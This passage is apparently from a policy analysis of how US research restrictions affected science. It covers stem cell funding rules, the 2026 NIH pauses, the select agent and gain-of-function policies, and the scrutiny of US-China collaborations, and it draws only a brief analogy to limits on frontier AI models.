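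Scott's explanation for the joint use is less convincing. He thought embryonic stem cell researchers were adopting iPS cells partly in case they lost federal money. But most papers published in 2010 must have come from projects that began in 2009 or early 2010, after Obama had loosened the rule and before the judge stopped the funding. Scientists may have remembered the Bush years and wanted protection anyway, but the need to compare iPS cells with embryonic stem cells explains the rise in joint use at least as well.

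The team also attributed the fast spread of iPS cells mainly to policy. Papers on human embryonic stem cells rose from one in 1999 to 12 in 2001, whereas papers on iPS cells rose from two to 158 in three years. But by 2007 hundreds of people knew how to grow pluripotent human cells, and the ingredients for reprogramming were cheap and easy to share. Researchers following Thomson in 1999 had needed scarce cells and a skill that almost nobody had. The slow start for embryonic cells also came before the Bush rule, although the lack of federal grants in those years was a result of policy too.

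These papers come from the first three years of a new method, when checking it against the old one mattered most, so they don't show that the two fields would always be inseparable. But they do show that a substitute can depend on the restricted material for some time after it appears to have replaced it. The same could happen when researchers use open-weight AI models (those anyone can download) in place of frontier models.

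### Companies developing cell therapies

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, found that the Bush rule harmed private companies, even though it let them use any cells they liked. The rule's defenders had expected little harm to industry. Huang and Jong argue that companies rely on publicly funded science for ideas, help when a project runs into trouble, and trained staff, so a funding limit could discourage investment even in projects that receive no public money. Jong told Benda (2019), in *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, that investors, equipment makers and clinical trial partners all look at the public funding outlook, so support from all of them weakens when it worsens.

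Huang and Jong used a commercial drug development database to track all cell therapies, including those made from adult cells. American companies started 26 projects in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while foreign companies started five in 2002 and 24 in 2005. American companies again started more projects than foreign ones in 2006. The paper also compares how often companies abandoned projects without finding another firm to take them on. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's project counts.

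| Projects started in | US projects | Foreign projects | US share | US projects that failed | Foreign projects that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 41 | 19 | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| 2001–2003 | 52 | 27 | 66% | 92% | 85% |
| 2004–2008 | 106 | 107 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 2009–2011 | 52 | 79 | 40% | 27% | 24% |

The low failure rates in the last row mostly reflect how little time those projects had had to fail.

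American companies started about 10 projects a year before the rule, 17 a year from 2001 to 2003 and 21 a year from 2004 to 2008, so the sharp contrast between 2002 and 2005 does not reflect the full periods. Their share of the world total hardly changed in the first three years and then fell, mainly because foreign companies expanded so fast. It kept falling after Obama revoked the rule. A restriction might take several years to affect the number of therapies ready for testing. That delay could explain the weak year in 2005, but not a recovery as early as 2006. Huang and Jong credit state programs such as Proposition 71 with the recovery, but California did not award its first research grants until 2007. Benda's summary of the version published in the Journal of Management Studies instead dates the recovery to the repeal in 2009, but the project counts in the 2014 paper show no rise then.

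The difference in failure rates is also small in absolute terms. Of the 52 American projects started from 2001 to 2003, 48 failed, and about 44 would have failed at the foreign rate. Huang and Jong's full statistical model, which adjusts for features of the company and the project, gives a larger and statistically significant gap. It predicts failure rates of 94 percent for American projects and 82 percent for foreign ones. In their simpler models, the extra American risk in those years is at best marginally significant. One of the full model's adjustments is for how long a project lasted, which is questionable because failure ends a project.

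The third piece of evidence is licensing deals between universities and companies. American universities' share of all cell therapy deals fell from 15.8 percent in 1998–2000 to 10.3 percent in 2001–2003. But the total number of deals grew from 63 to 107, so the universities made about 10 deals in the first period and 11 in the second. Their share fell because companies made more deals with each other. It had also fallen much further before the rule, from 34 percent in 1986–1997 to 15.8 percent.

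The main problem is that very few of these therapies could have involved human embryonic cells, since regulators cleared the first trial of one, Geron's, only in 2009. To set back the industry, the rule would have had to deter investors from cell therapy in general, including work on adult cells, which the federal government was funding generously. That is possible, and Blomfield and Vakili found a similar spillover among academic scientists. But American biotechnology companies also had trouble raising money after the stock market crash of 2000 to 2002, and comparing them with foreign companies accounts for this only if the crash hit both equally. The paper makes a reasonable case that public funding affects private plans, but its evidence that this particular rule set back the American industry is weak.

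### NIH's pause in 2026

In January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, which lists the lines that scientists may study with federal grants. It also asked the public whether other methods could reduce or replace the use of embryonic cells (NIH, 2026). The 503 lines already on the registry remain eligible for federal funding.

Like the Bush rule, the pause allows federal money for old lines but not new ones. It restricts scientists much less, though, because they can choose from 503 lines instead of 21, and more than 200 of the 503 carry mutations linked to disease. In NIH's press release, director Jay Bhattacharya called the pause temporary.

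NIH gives two main reasons. First, laboratories have been submitting fewer new lines, and the last approval was in December 2023. Second, NIH's spending on embryonic stem cell research has been roughly flat since 2019, while its spending on iPS cells has kept rising. This is good evidence that iPS cells have become the more popular choice for new work, but weaker evidence that embryonic cells are becoming obsolete. Scientists with 503 lines available have little reason to submit another, and a flat budget means reviewers kept finding embryonic projects worth funding.

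The ISSCR, which represents nearly 5,000 scientists and others in the field, told NIH in April that the pause was unjustified. It argues that newer systems still rely on embryonic cells as the benchmark, as Scott's team found 15 years earlier. Its strongest new evidence is that therapies made from embryonic cells have reached Phase III trials, usually the last stage before approval, for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a drug-resistant form of epilepsy. In late 2024, nearly half of all trials using products from these cells were in the United States.

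Louttit, by contrast, cites a review that found embryonic and iPS therapies in trials for many of the same diseases, with iPS trials expanding since 2019 and embryonic ones tapering off. Both accounts can be right, because the embryonic therapies had a head start of almost a decade. Louttit wants NIH to end funding for embryonic work altogether. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2026), a conservative think tank, also wants NIH to stop funding it, because the cells can form tumors. It concedes that iPS cells can too, but argues that their risk may be easier for researchers to control.

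Scientific societies differed in how strongly they defended new lines. ASH's survey of its members found a consensus that the approved lines were sufficient for most regenerative medicine and for studying development. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to resume reviewing new lines but also listed areas where more money could help develop alternatives. These responses suggest that the pause does little immediate damage to most research and that a ban on the existing lines would do far more.

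NIH stopped taking comments on April 24. Its page for the request, last updated in June, lists no decision, and no public sign of one has appeared since.

### Fetal tissue and the decline that NIH cited

One day before the stem cell notice, NIH ended its support for research using human fetal tissue from elective abortions. Scientists use this tissue to study early development and to give mice parts of a human immune system, for example in research on HIV. NIH applied the policy immediately to its own laboratories and everyone it funds.

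In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) justified the decision much as NIH justified the stem cell pause. Bhattacharya said that research with fetal tissue had been declining since 2019, that NIH had supported only 77 projects in fiscal 2024, and that validated alternatives were increasingly available. NIH named organoids (miniature organs grown from stem cells), chips that carry living tissue, and computer models.

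But the first Trump administration restricted fetal tissue research in the same year, 2019. In June it stopped NIH's own scientists from acquiring new fetal tissue from elective abortions. From September, outside applicants had to explain why no other tissue would do, and their proposals faced stricter ethics review (Yeager, *NIH Announces Details of Human Fetal Tissue Research Restrictions*). In 2020 a review board filled with abortion opponents rejected almost every proposal it considered, although the proposals had already passed NIH's scientific review. The Biden administration removed these restrictions in 2021.

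Jerome Zack, an immunologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that NIH was supporting fewer projects because of this history of restrictions. If he is right, the government first reduced the research and then cited the reduction as a reason to end it. The timing fits his explanation, because gradual improvement in organoids would not by itself make a decline begin in 2019. But NIH says the decline continued steadily, including after 2021. Better alternatives could explain the later decline, and so could caution, since a scientist who had lost a grant in 2020 had good reason to expect another reversal after the next election. Zack has an obvious interest in the matter, and no study separates these causes, but NIH's figures can't support its conclusion unless the earlier restrictions can be ruled out as an explanation.

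Zack says there are no good alternatives to fetal tissue for his work, and HealthDay's *NIH ends funding for research using human fetal tissue* (2026) quotes the ISSCR's policy director, Tyler Lamb, calling the tissue "the gold standard for revealing how human cells and organs form". NIH still permits tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, but Scientific American reports that it does not work well for research. Scientists can keep their existing grants but can't spend them on experiments with the excluded tissue, so Zack will have to separate that work from the rest of his laboratory, as stem cell scientists did under Bush. He sees few other sources of money.

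On October 20, 2026, the Defense Department also prohibited the use of fetal tissue from elective abortions in research it supports, according to *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site.

Restrictions are a less likely cause of the fall in new embryonic lines than of the decline in fetal tissue research. NIH was still accepting new lines while submissions fell, so the fall probably reflects the number of lines already in the registry and the success of iPS cells. Under the pause, NIH now approves no new lines whatever the demand, so any count of approvals after January 2026 would reflect NIH's decision.

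## US rules on dangerous pathogens

US rules on dangerous pathogens exist for safety, whereas the stem cell rule came from a moral objection to destroying embryos. Congress wanted to keep the pathogens away from terrorists, and later presidents wanted to prevent laboratory accidents. But vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance depend on work with the same pathogens, so the rules can also slow research that protects people. A limit on frontier AI models could similarly slow safety research that uses those models.

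### The select agent rules

In 1995, no US law prevented a private person from owning plague bacteria. That year Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used faked letterhead to order three vials from a culture collection. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the case led to a 1996 law and to the first rules, which took effect in April 1997. Morse works at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the framework, so he knows the rules well but is not neutral about them.

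The first rules covered 42 organisms and toxins, called select agents, but only when laboratories shipped or received them. In fall 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of laboratories that held anthrax bacteria, but the CDC knew only of those that had sent or received them since 1997.

Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred some people from handling select agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. A second law, in 2002, required every laboratory holding a select agent to register, secure the agent, accept inspections, and submit the names and fingerprints of everyone with access so that their backgrounds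 could be checked. By the end of 2012, the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved 13,171 people.

At first, laboratories had to apply the same controls to every agent on the list. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous ones, and a federal panel selected 13 for this top tier. Because the FBI had by then concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with 30 years' experience, had sent the anthrax letters, laboratories with top-tier agents had to keep assessing their staff. They also had to put three physical barriers and an alarm system around the agents. According to *Trimming tiers*, the government has published criteria for adding agents to the top tier but none for removing them, and has changed the tier only twice, adding one agent each time.

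It is hard to tell how much security the rules provide. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010 and lost one shipment out of 3,412, but no comparable records exist from before the rules. Many of the listed organisms also occur in nature, so controlling laboratories can't cut off every source.

### More papers at a higher cost

In 2010, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of how the rules affected research, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent.

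Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002 by most of the study's measures. The number of papers per year rose markedly, even excluding reviews and other papers that the rules could not affect. More scientists published, and many were new to the field. Some well-known researchers had said they would give up select agent work rather than comply with the rules, but newcomers more than replaced them.

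Many of the newcomers left, and turnover among authors rose in select agent research but not in the comparison field, *Klebsiella* research. Dias and colleagues count this as one of two negative effects. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. *Klebsiella* research had no similar influx of newcomers, so the higher turnover is weak evidence that the rules drove anyone out.

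More institutions took part in the research and they collaborated more, although Dias and colleagues had expected the work to concentrate in a few institutions that could afford secure laboratories. Co-authorship with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax studies that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This decline is odd because the rules mainly restrict possession of the organism. The rules may have made foreign partnerships look risky in general, or the decline may have had another cause.

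The other negative effect was on cost, and it was much larger. The table converts Morse's figures for papers per million dollars of research funding into a cost per paper.

| Research on | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
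| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fivefold raw increase in the cost of select agent research. *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, however. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* instead reported that the figure for the comparison organism had stayed the same. If so, the raw increases would need no adjustment.

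### Compliance costs and new money

The comparison with *Klebsiella* controls for cost increases that affected all of microbiology, such as universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. It does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the bioterrorism funding that arrived at the same time, because *Klebsiella* research was not subject to the rules and received none of the funding. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had $270 million for bioterrorism research in fiscal 2002 and between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*.

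A sudden increase in funding lowers the number of papers per dollar even without new rules. Laboratories have to build, hire and train before they can publish, and the newly funded projects may be less promising than those that won grants when money was scarce. The kind of research may also have changed. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not adjust for this, or for the high cost of animal studies in secure laboratories. A vaccine trial in monkeys costs far more than a study of bacterial genes and may produce only one paper.

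The figures for anthrax suggest that this effect could be large. Papers per dollar fell by a factor of 5.7, so if the number of papers doubled, funding must have grown more than elevenfold. Few fields could absorb such an increase in a few years without becoming less efficient.

Interviews give a rough idea of how the rules burdened researchers. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Money for experiments also went to guards, cameras and walls. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules were affecting their collaborations.

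If the work took twice as long, labor costs would roughly double. Doubled labor costs could explain the whole increase for Ebola, but less than half the increase for anthrax unless security spending was also very large. The rules probably made the research substantially more expensive, but the fivefold figure can't be attributed to them alone. A better test would compare research on live anthrax bacteria with anthrax research that didn't need live bacteria, since both could receive the new money but the rules mainly affected work on live bacteria.

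Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 she had waited about a month for permission to enter the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, she said, new staff needed six to nine months to get into even the next level down, where they trained. She had also spent nine months trying to get a German laboratory's sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The US select agent rules were only partly responsible for these delays, because the Army has its own additional regulations and other countries had also adopted strict rules.

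Even so, in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. They considered the background check the most effective part of the rules, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

### Institutions that gave up the work

The number of institutions in the field grew in the first years, but some later dropped out. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed people at universities, companies, government agencies, and public health and veterinary laboratories. They found that security expenses and a growing administrative burden had contributed to some institutions' decisions to stop supporting select agent research. Others had cut the number of people in their programs and taken fewer visiting scientists, because each person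 with access needed vetting.

Delays could also lead scientists to switch to work that the rules did not cover. Such moves were hard to detect among stem cell scientists, and Berger and colleagues could not measure them either. They interviewed a limited number of people, did not try to estimate how common each problem was, and found little or no quantitative data on lost staff or knowledge. Their interviews are good evidence that these losses occurred, but not that they outweighed the growth that Dias and colleagues had found earlier. The interviews also cover a later period, after the government had introduced the stricter top tier and long after the surge in new funding.

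Public health laboratories have to handle dangerous organisms to identify them in patients. People whom Berger and colleagues interviewed suggested limiting the cost of the rules by setting aside money for compliance, for example from the CDC's emergency preparedness grants to these laboratories.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The select agent rules control who may hold an organism and how, whereas later policies have restricted particular experiments. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The SARS and MERS viruses are coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks in people. The White House also asked scientists already funded to do such work to stop voluntarily. Privately funded work remained legal.

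An agency head could exempt a project from the pause if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had let 10 of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

Researchers had complained from the start that the definition also covered protective work. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, had to stop developing an animal model for testing vaccines and drugs against MERS. Influenza researchers raised similar concerns about vaccine work. The exemptions support this complaint, because NIH decided that nearly half of the projects it had stopped were urgently needed. NIH granted exemptions based on how much the country needed the research, so an exemption does not show that a project was safe.

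Nobody appears to have measured how the pause affected publications. Measuring this would be difficult because only 11 projects remained stopped for the whole pause, while scientists publish thousands of papers a year on influenza alone. A serious loss to one line of research could be too small to detect in the total number of papers.

The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of the riskiest projects. In 2024 it announced new rules that, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, required special review for more studies, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered.

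### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for a new policy to replace the 2024 rules. It also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Scientists reacted much as they had in 2014. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter oversight, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Several other experts feared that its broad wording would stop low-risk studies with large benefits.

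The government missed its deadlines for the new policy. Critics of gain-of-function research were disappointed too, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The policy came out in July 2026, more than a year after the order. The table compares it with the two earlier approaches.

| | Select agent rules | 2014–2017 pause | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms covered | A fixed list | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any harmful biological agent |
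| Who has to comply | Anyone in the country | Scientists seeking new federal funding | Scientists and institutions with federal life science funding |
| What it restricts | Possession, use and transfer | Funding for certain experiments | Funding for seven kinds of outcome |
| How work can continue | Registration and background checks | Exemption for urgent need | Independent review of borderline projects |

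The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Research with only the potential to produce such an outcome can still get funding, but a new independent board must review it first and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. The board can review a project faster during a declared health emergency or if the project is critical to national security.

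Federally funded institutions must check all their life science research against the definitions, including privately funded work. They can still legally do privately funded work that falls within the definitions, as they could with new stem cell lines under Bush, but they must report it to the government. Companies with no federal funding don't have to check or report their research, but under the policy, ignoring its standards could affect their eligibility for future funding. The policy doesn't apply to purely computational research unless it involves countries or institutions that the government considers a security concern.

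NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's main argument for the independent board is that agencies should not assess the safety of research they fund. This is reasonable, since an agency that has chosen a project has an interest in seeing it continue. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also stresses that no earlier policy had explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research.

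### Projects caught by the definitions

NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't normally expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Others studied antibodies, proteins the immune system uses to fight viruses, and did not use pathogens directly. NIH later paused at least several more projects.

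These projects are the best evidence that the 2025 suspension covered more than the research it was meant to stop. They are weaker evidence against the 2026 policy, which might allow a tuberculosis study under its test of serious harm to society. Researchers can't yet find out, because the paused projects will stay paused until the board exists and NIH has issued its own instructions, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

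Scientists disagree about how the policy will work in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but under a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The policy could therefore be too permissive if reviewers use the footnote to approve a great deal, or too restrictive if they ignore it.

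The policy says it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defenses against biological weapons. ASM (2026), the main US society of microbiologists, supports strong oversight but argues that the prohibited categories are so broad that ending research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research on detecting, preventing and treating disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

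The penalties encourage caution. A scientist who fails to recognize and report that an experiment has become dangerous can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, notes that researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict the result. Someone choosing between two projects therefore has a strong reason to pick the one nobody could question, even if the other would probably pass review. University lawyers were similarly cautious about the stem cell rule.

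The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply, so both deadlines had passed by the end of November 2026. There is no public sign of the board or of NIH's instructions. The affected projects have now been paused for more than a year, but it is too early to tell from publication data how much research has been lost.

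## Scrutiny of US research ties with China

Under the Bush rule, American stem cell scientists limited their losses partly by working with foreign colleagues. From 2018, the US government scrutinized scientists' collaborations with colleagues in China. Unlike US export controls on advanced computer chips, this policy targeted researchers. Joint research remained legal, but the government enforced rules on disclosing foreign jobs and money, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants or posts, or go to prison.

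### The investigations and how they ended

Scientists who apply for federal grants must list their other positions, funding and financial interests. On August 20, 2018, NIH director Francis Collins wrote to American universities, calling for investigations into undisclosed foreign funding. NIH staff also compared grant documents with published papers, which might show a second post at a Chinese university. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives the agency's count of cases up to June 12, 2026.

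| Outcome | Scientists |
|---|---|
| Named in allegations since 2017 | 721 |
| NIH contacted their institution | 273 |
| NIH found a serious violation | 236 |
| Removed from NIH grants | 179 |
| Of these, dismissed or resigned | 122 |
| NIH found no violation | 10 |
| Convicted of a crime | 3 |

Serious violations include undisclosed grants, patents, company shares and awards from talent programs. NIH found at least one serious violation in 86 percent of the 273 cases it raised with institutions. It had not raised the other 448 allegations with institutions, so the figure does not show how common such violations were. About 89 percent of the 273 cases involved China, and 74 percent of the scientists were Asian. New cases peaked in 2019.

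Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the Justice Department's China Initiative, a separate criminal program, in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Its goals, as reproduced by USC, included a strategy for "non-traditional collectors" such as university researchers. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that the great majority of the academics charged were accused of making errors on government forms or false statements, and that more cases were dismissed than led to convictions.

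The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

The Justice Department announced the end of the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The next day, Thorp (2022) argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. That criticism fits the prosecutions better than the NIH cases, in which most of the scientists had broken disclosure rules. The NIH reviews continued, and 26 were still open in June 2026.

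### Output of scientists with Chinese co-authors

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the NIH investigations reduced the output of American life scientists. The study followed 35,140 heads of research groups who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 others who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries, but not in China. The study compared the two groups' papers from 2015–2018 with those from 2019–2021. Because everyone in both groups had foreign co-authors, pandemic travel restrictions should have affected both, though perhaps not equally.

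Relative to the comparison group, scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2 to 4 percent fewer papers in the life sciences, and citations to all their papers fell by about 10 percent. The raw averages give nearly the same result for citations. Yearly citations per scientist fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, from 114 to 48 in the comparison group and from 384 to 147 in the group with Chinese co-authors. The comparison group kept 42 percent of its earlier level, while the group with Chinese co-authors kept 38 percent, a share about 9 percent smaller.

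Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers were worse or other scientists were less willing to cite them. Some of the missing citations may be ones that scientists in China would have made. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that research teams in China cited American papers less from 2016. The American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5 percent of its usual level. American teams cited Chinese work as often as before. US scientists who used to publish with colleagues in China probably had more Chinese readers to lose than those who worked with colleagues in other countries, so the 10 percent fall in citations may overstate any decline in the quality of the research.

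The scientists did not make up for lost Chinese partners by working more with other countries. Citations fell even for papers they wrote with colleagues inside the United States. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists. Some said they had relied on laboratories and equipment in China, and many said they had recruited students and postdocs through their partners there. In stem cell research, by contrast, American papers with foreign co-authors showed no measurable loss after 2001.

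### Effects on people whom nobody investigated

NIH's cases are too few to explain these results. Even if all 273 scientists had belonged to Jia's group of 35,140, they would have been less than 1 percent of it. The decline was also no larger at institutions with publicly reported investigations than at others. Scientists told the interviewers that they could still legally use federal money for work with China, but that any mistake in reporting might bring intense scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between their Chinese partners and their grants.

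Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66 percent worried that working with Chinese researchers would put them under suspicion.

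The survey probably overstates the fear, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample was not random, and they ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case. But two similar surveys gave largely consistent results, and NIH later accepted part of the complaint. *Pandora's Box* quotes NIH director Monica Bertagnolli as recognizing that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

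Flynn and colleagues found losses even among scientists with no professional link to China. They used names to identify ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States and matched them with other scientists of similar output and career age. From 2016 to 2019, the ethnically Chinese scientists published about 8 percent fewer papers than expected from the comparison group and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. The fall in papers was just as large for those who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or past addresses and had never cited Chinese work. The fall was about 5.5 percent for people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in the United States.

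Jia's data don't fit this account well. Among scientists without Chinese co-authors, Asian scientists' citations rose by about 9 percent relative to those of non-Asian scientists after 2018. Differences between the samples may explain some of the conflict. Jia's team studied established life scientists and used an "Asian" category that includes people with no Chinese ancestry, while Flynn's team covered all the sciences.

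Another problem is that the decline Flynn and colleagues found begins in 2016, two years before the NIH letter and the China Initiative. They attribute it to a chilling effect from anti-Chinese rhetoric, which rose sharply during that year's presidential campaign. The rhetoric could have influenced students choosing a university, but most papers published in 2016 must have come from earlier work. The drop in American stem cell research in 2001 also came too early for its supposed cause. Flynn's 8 percent is therefore an estimate of the effect of the whole political climate, and possibly of something else that was already under way. Jia's figures are closer to the effect of the investigations.

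### The fields that lost most

In Jia's data, citations fell most in fields where Americans and Chinese often worked together, such as materials engineering, materials chemistry and nanotechnology. The decline was 6 points larger where the share of joint papers was 4 percentage points higher. Fields that depended more on NIH money also had larger declines, but the difference was smaller, at 2.7 points for a 14-point higher share of NIH-funded papers. The NIH pattern is better evidence that the investigations caused the decline, since the pandemic would also have hurt fields that depended on Chinese partners.

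Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, looked beyond the life sciences. They matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. The first group later received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second, though some of that gap may come from scientists who stopped applying. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second, and the losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. People of Asian descent made up 56 percent of the first group but 64 percent of its members who stopped publishing.

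Many scientists changed topics. Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found no significant loss of federal funding among those who switched, compared with switchers in the other group. Switching may have protected them, or scientists with strong reputations may have found it easier to win money for something new. Switching did not help Asian or early-career scientists. In fields with high dropout rates, including particle physics and nanotechnology, those who switched lost even more funding.

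### Losses in China

The break also hurt Chinese science. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6 percent and their papers in top journals by about 9 percent. They found new co-authors, but these were weaker on average. Flynn's team found no significant loss among researchers in China who had relied on American work, but it measured reliance by citations rather than co-authorship, and its data end in 2019.

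Aghion and colleagues estimate that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 and would have published 72,000 without the American restrictions. They call the aggregate effect modest because total output was only about 4 percent lower and China's growth continued. The top-journal figure is a rough extrapolation, but if it is right, China lost a sixth of its top-journal papers, which is a substantial loss.

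US-China collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, although the United States remains China's largest research partner. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) attributes most of the fall in joint papers to Chinese and Chinese-American scholars in the United States, but notes that this needs more study.

### Policy, recruitment and the pandemic

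Xie's team also used addresses on papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and then left. The team counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the 2023 published version by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began. The share of departing scientists who went to China rose from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021.

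If the 75 percent is the increase from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018. Departures had been growing by about 7 percent a year until then, and grew by about 20 percent a year afterward. At the earlier rate, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than actually did. The policy, or anything else that changed after 2018, could account for the difference.

Recruitment probably accounts for much of the earlier growth. China started programs to attract its scientists home in 2006 and expanded them in 2008 and 2011. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that yearly returns from all countries, counted from papers in elite journals, rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Chemists who returned outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States,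 but life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. Better opportunities in China are therefore a good explanation for why chemists left but a weaker one for life scientists, who worked in NIH's field and had the most departures in Xie's data, over 1,000 in 2021.

Xie's 2022 version shows a smaller change in trend for junior scientists. By 2018, their returns to China were already four to five times the 2005–2010 level. Outside the life sciences, they reached five to six times that level in 2021, growing at about the same pace as before. Returns of experienced scientists accelerated more clearly.

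The pandemic complicates any count of researchers' moves in 2020 and 2021. Travel restrictions must have delayed some moves, while hostility toward Asians encouraged others. When Xie's team asked researchers why they felt unsafe, 67 percent chose government investigations and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence.

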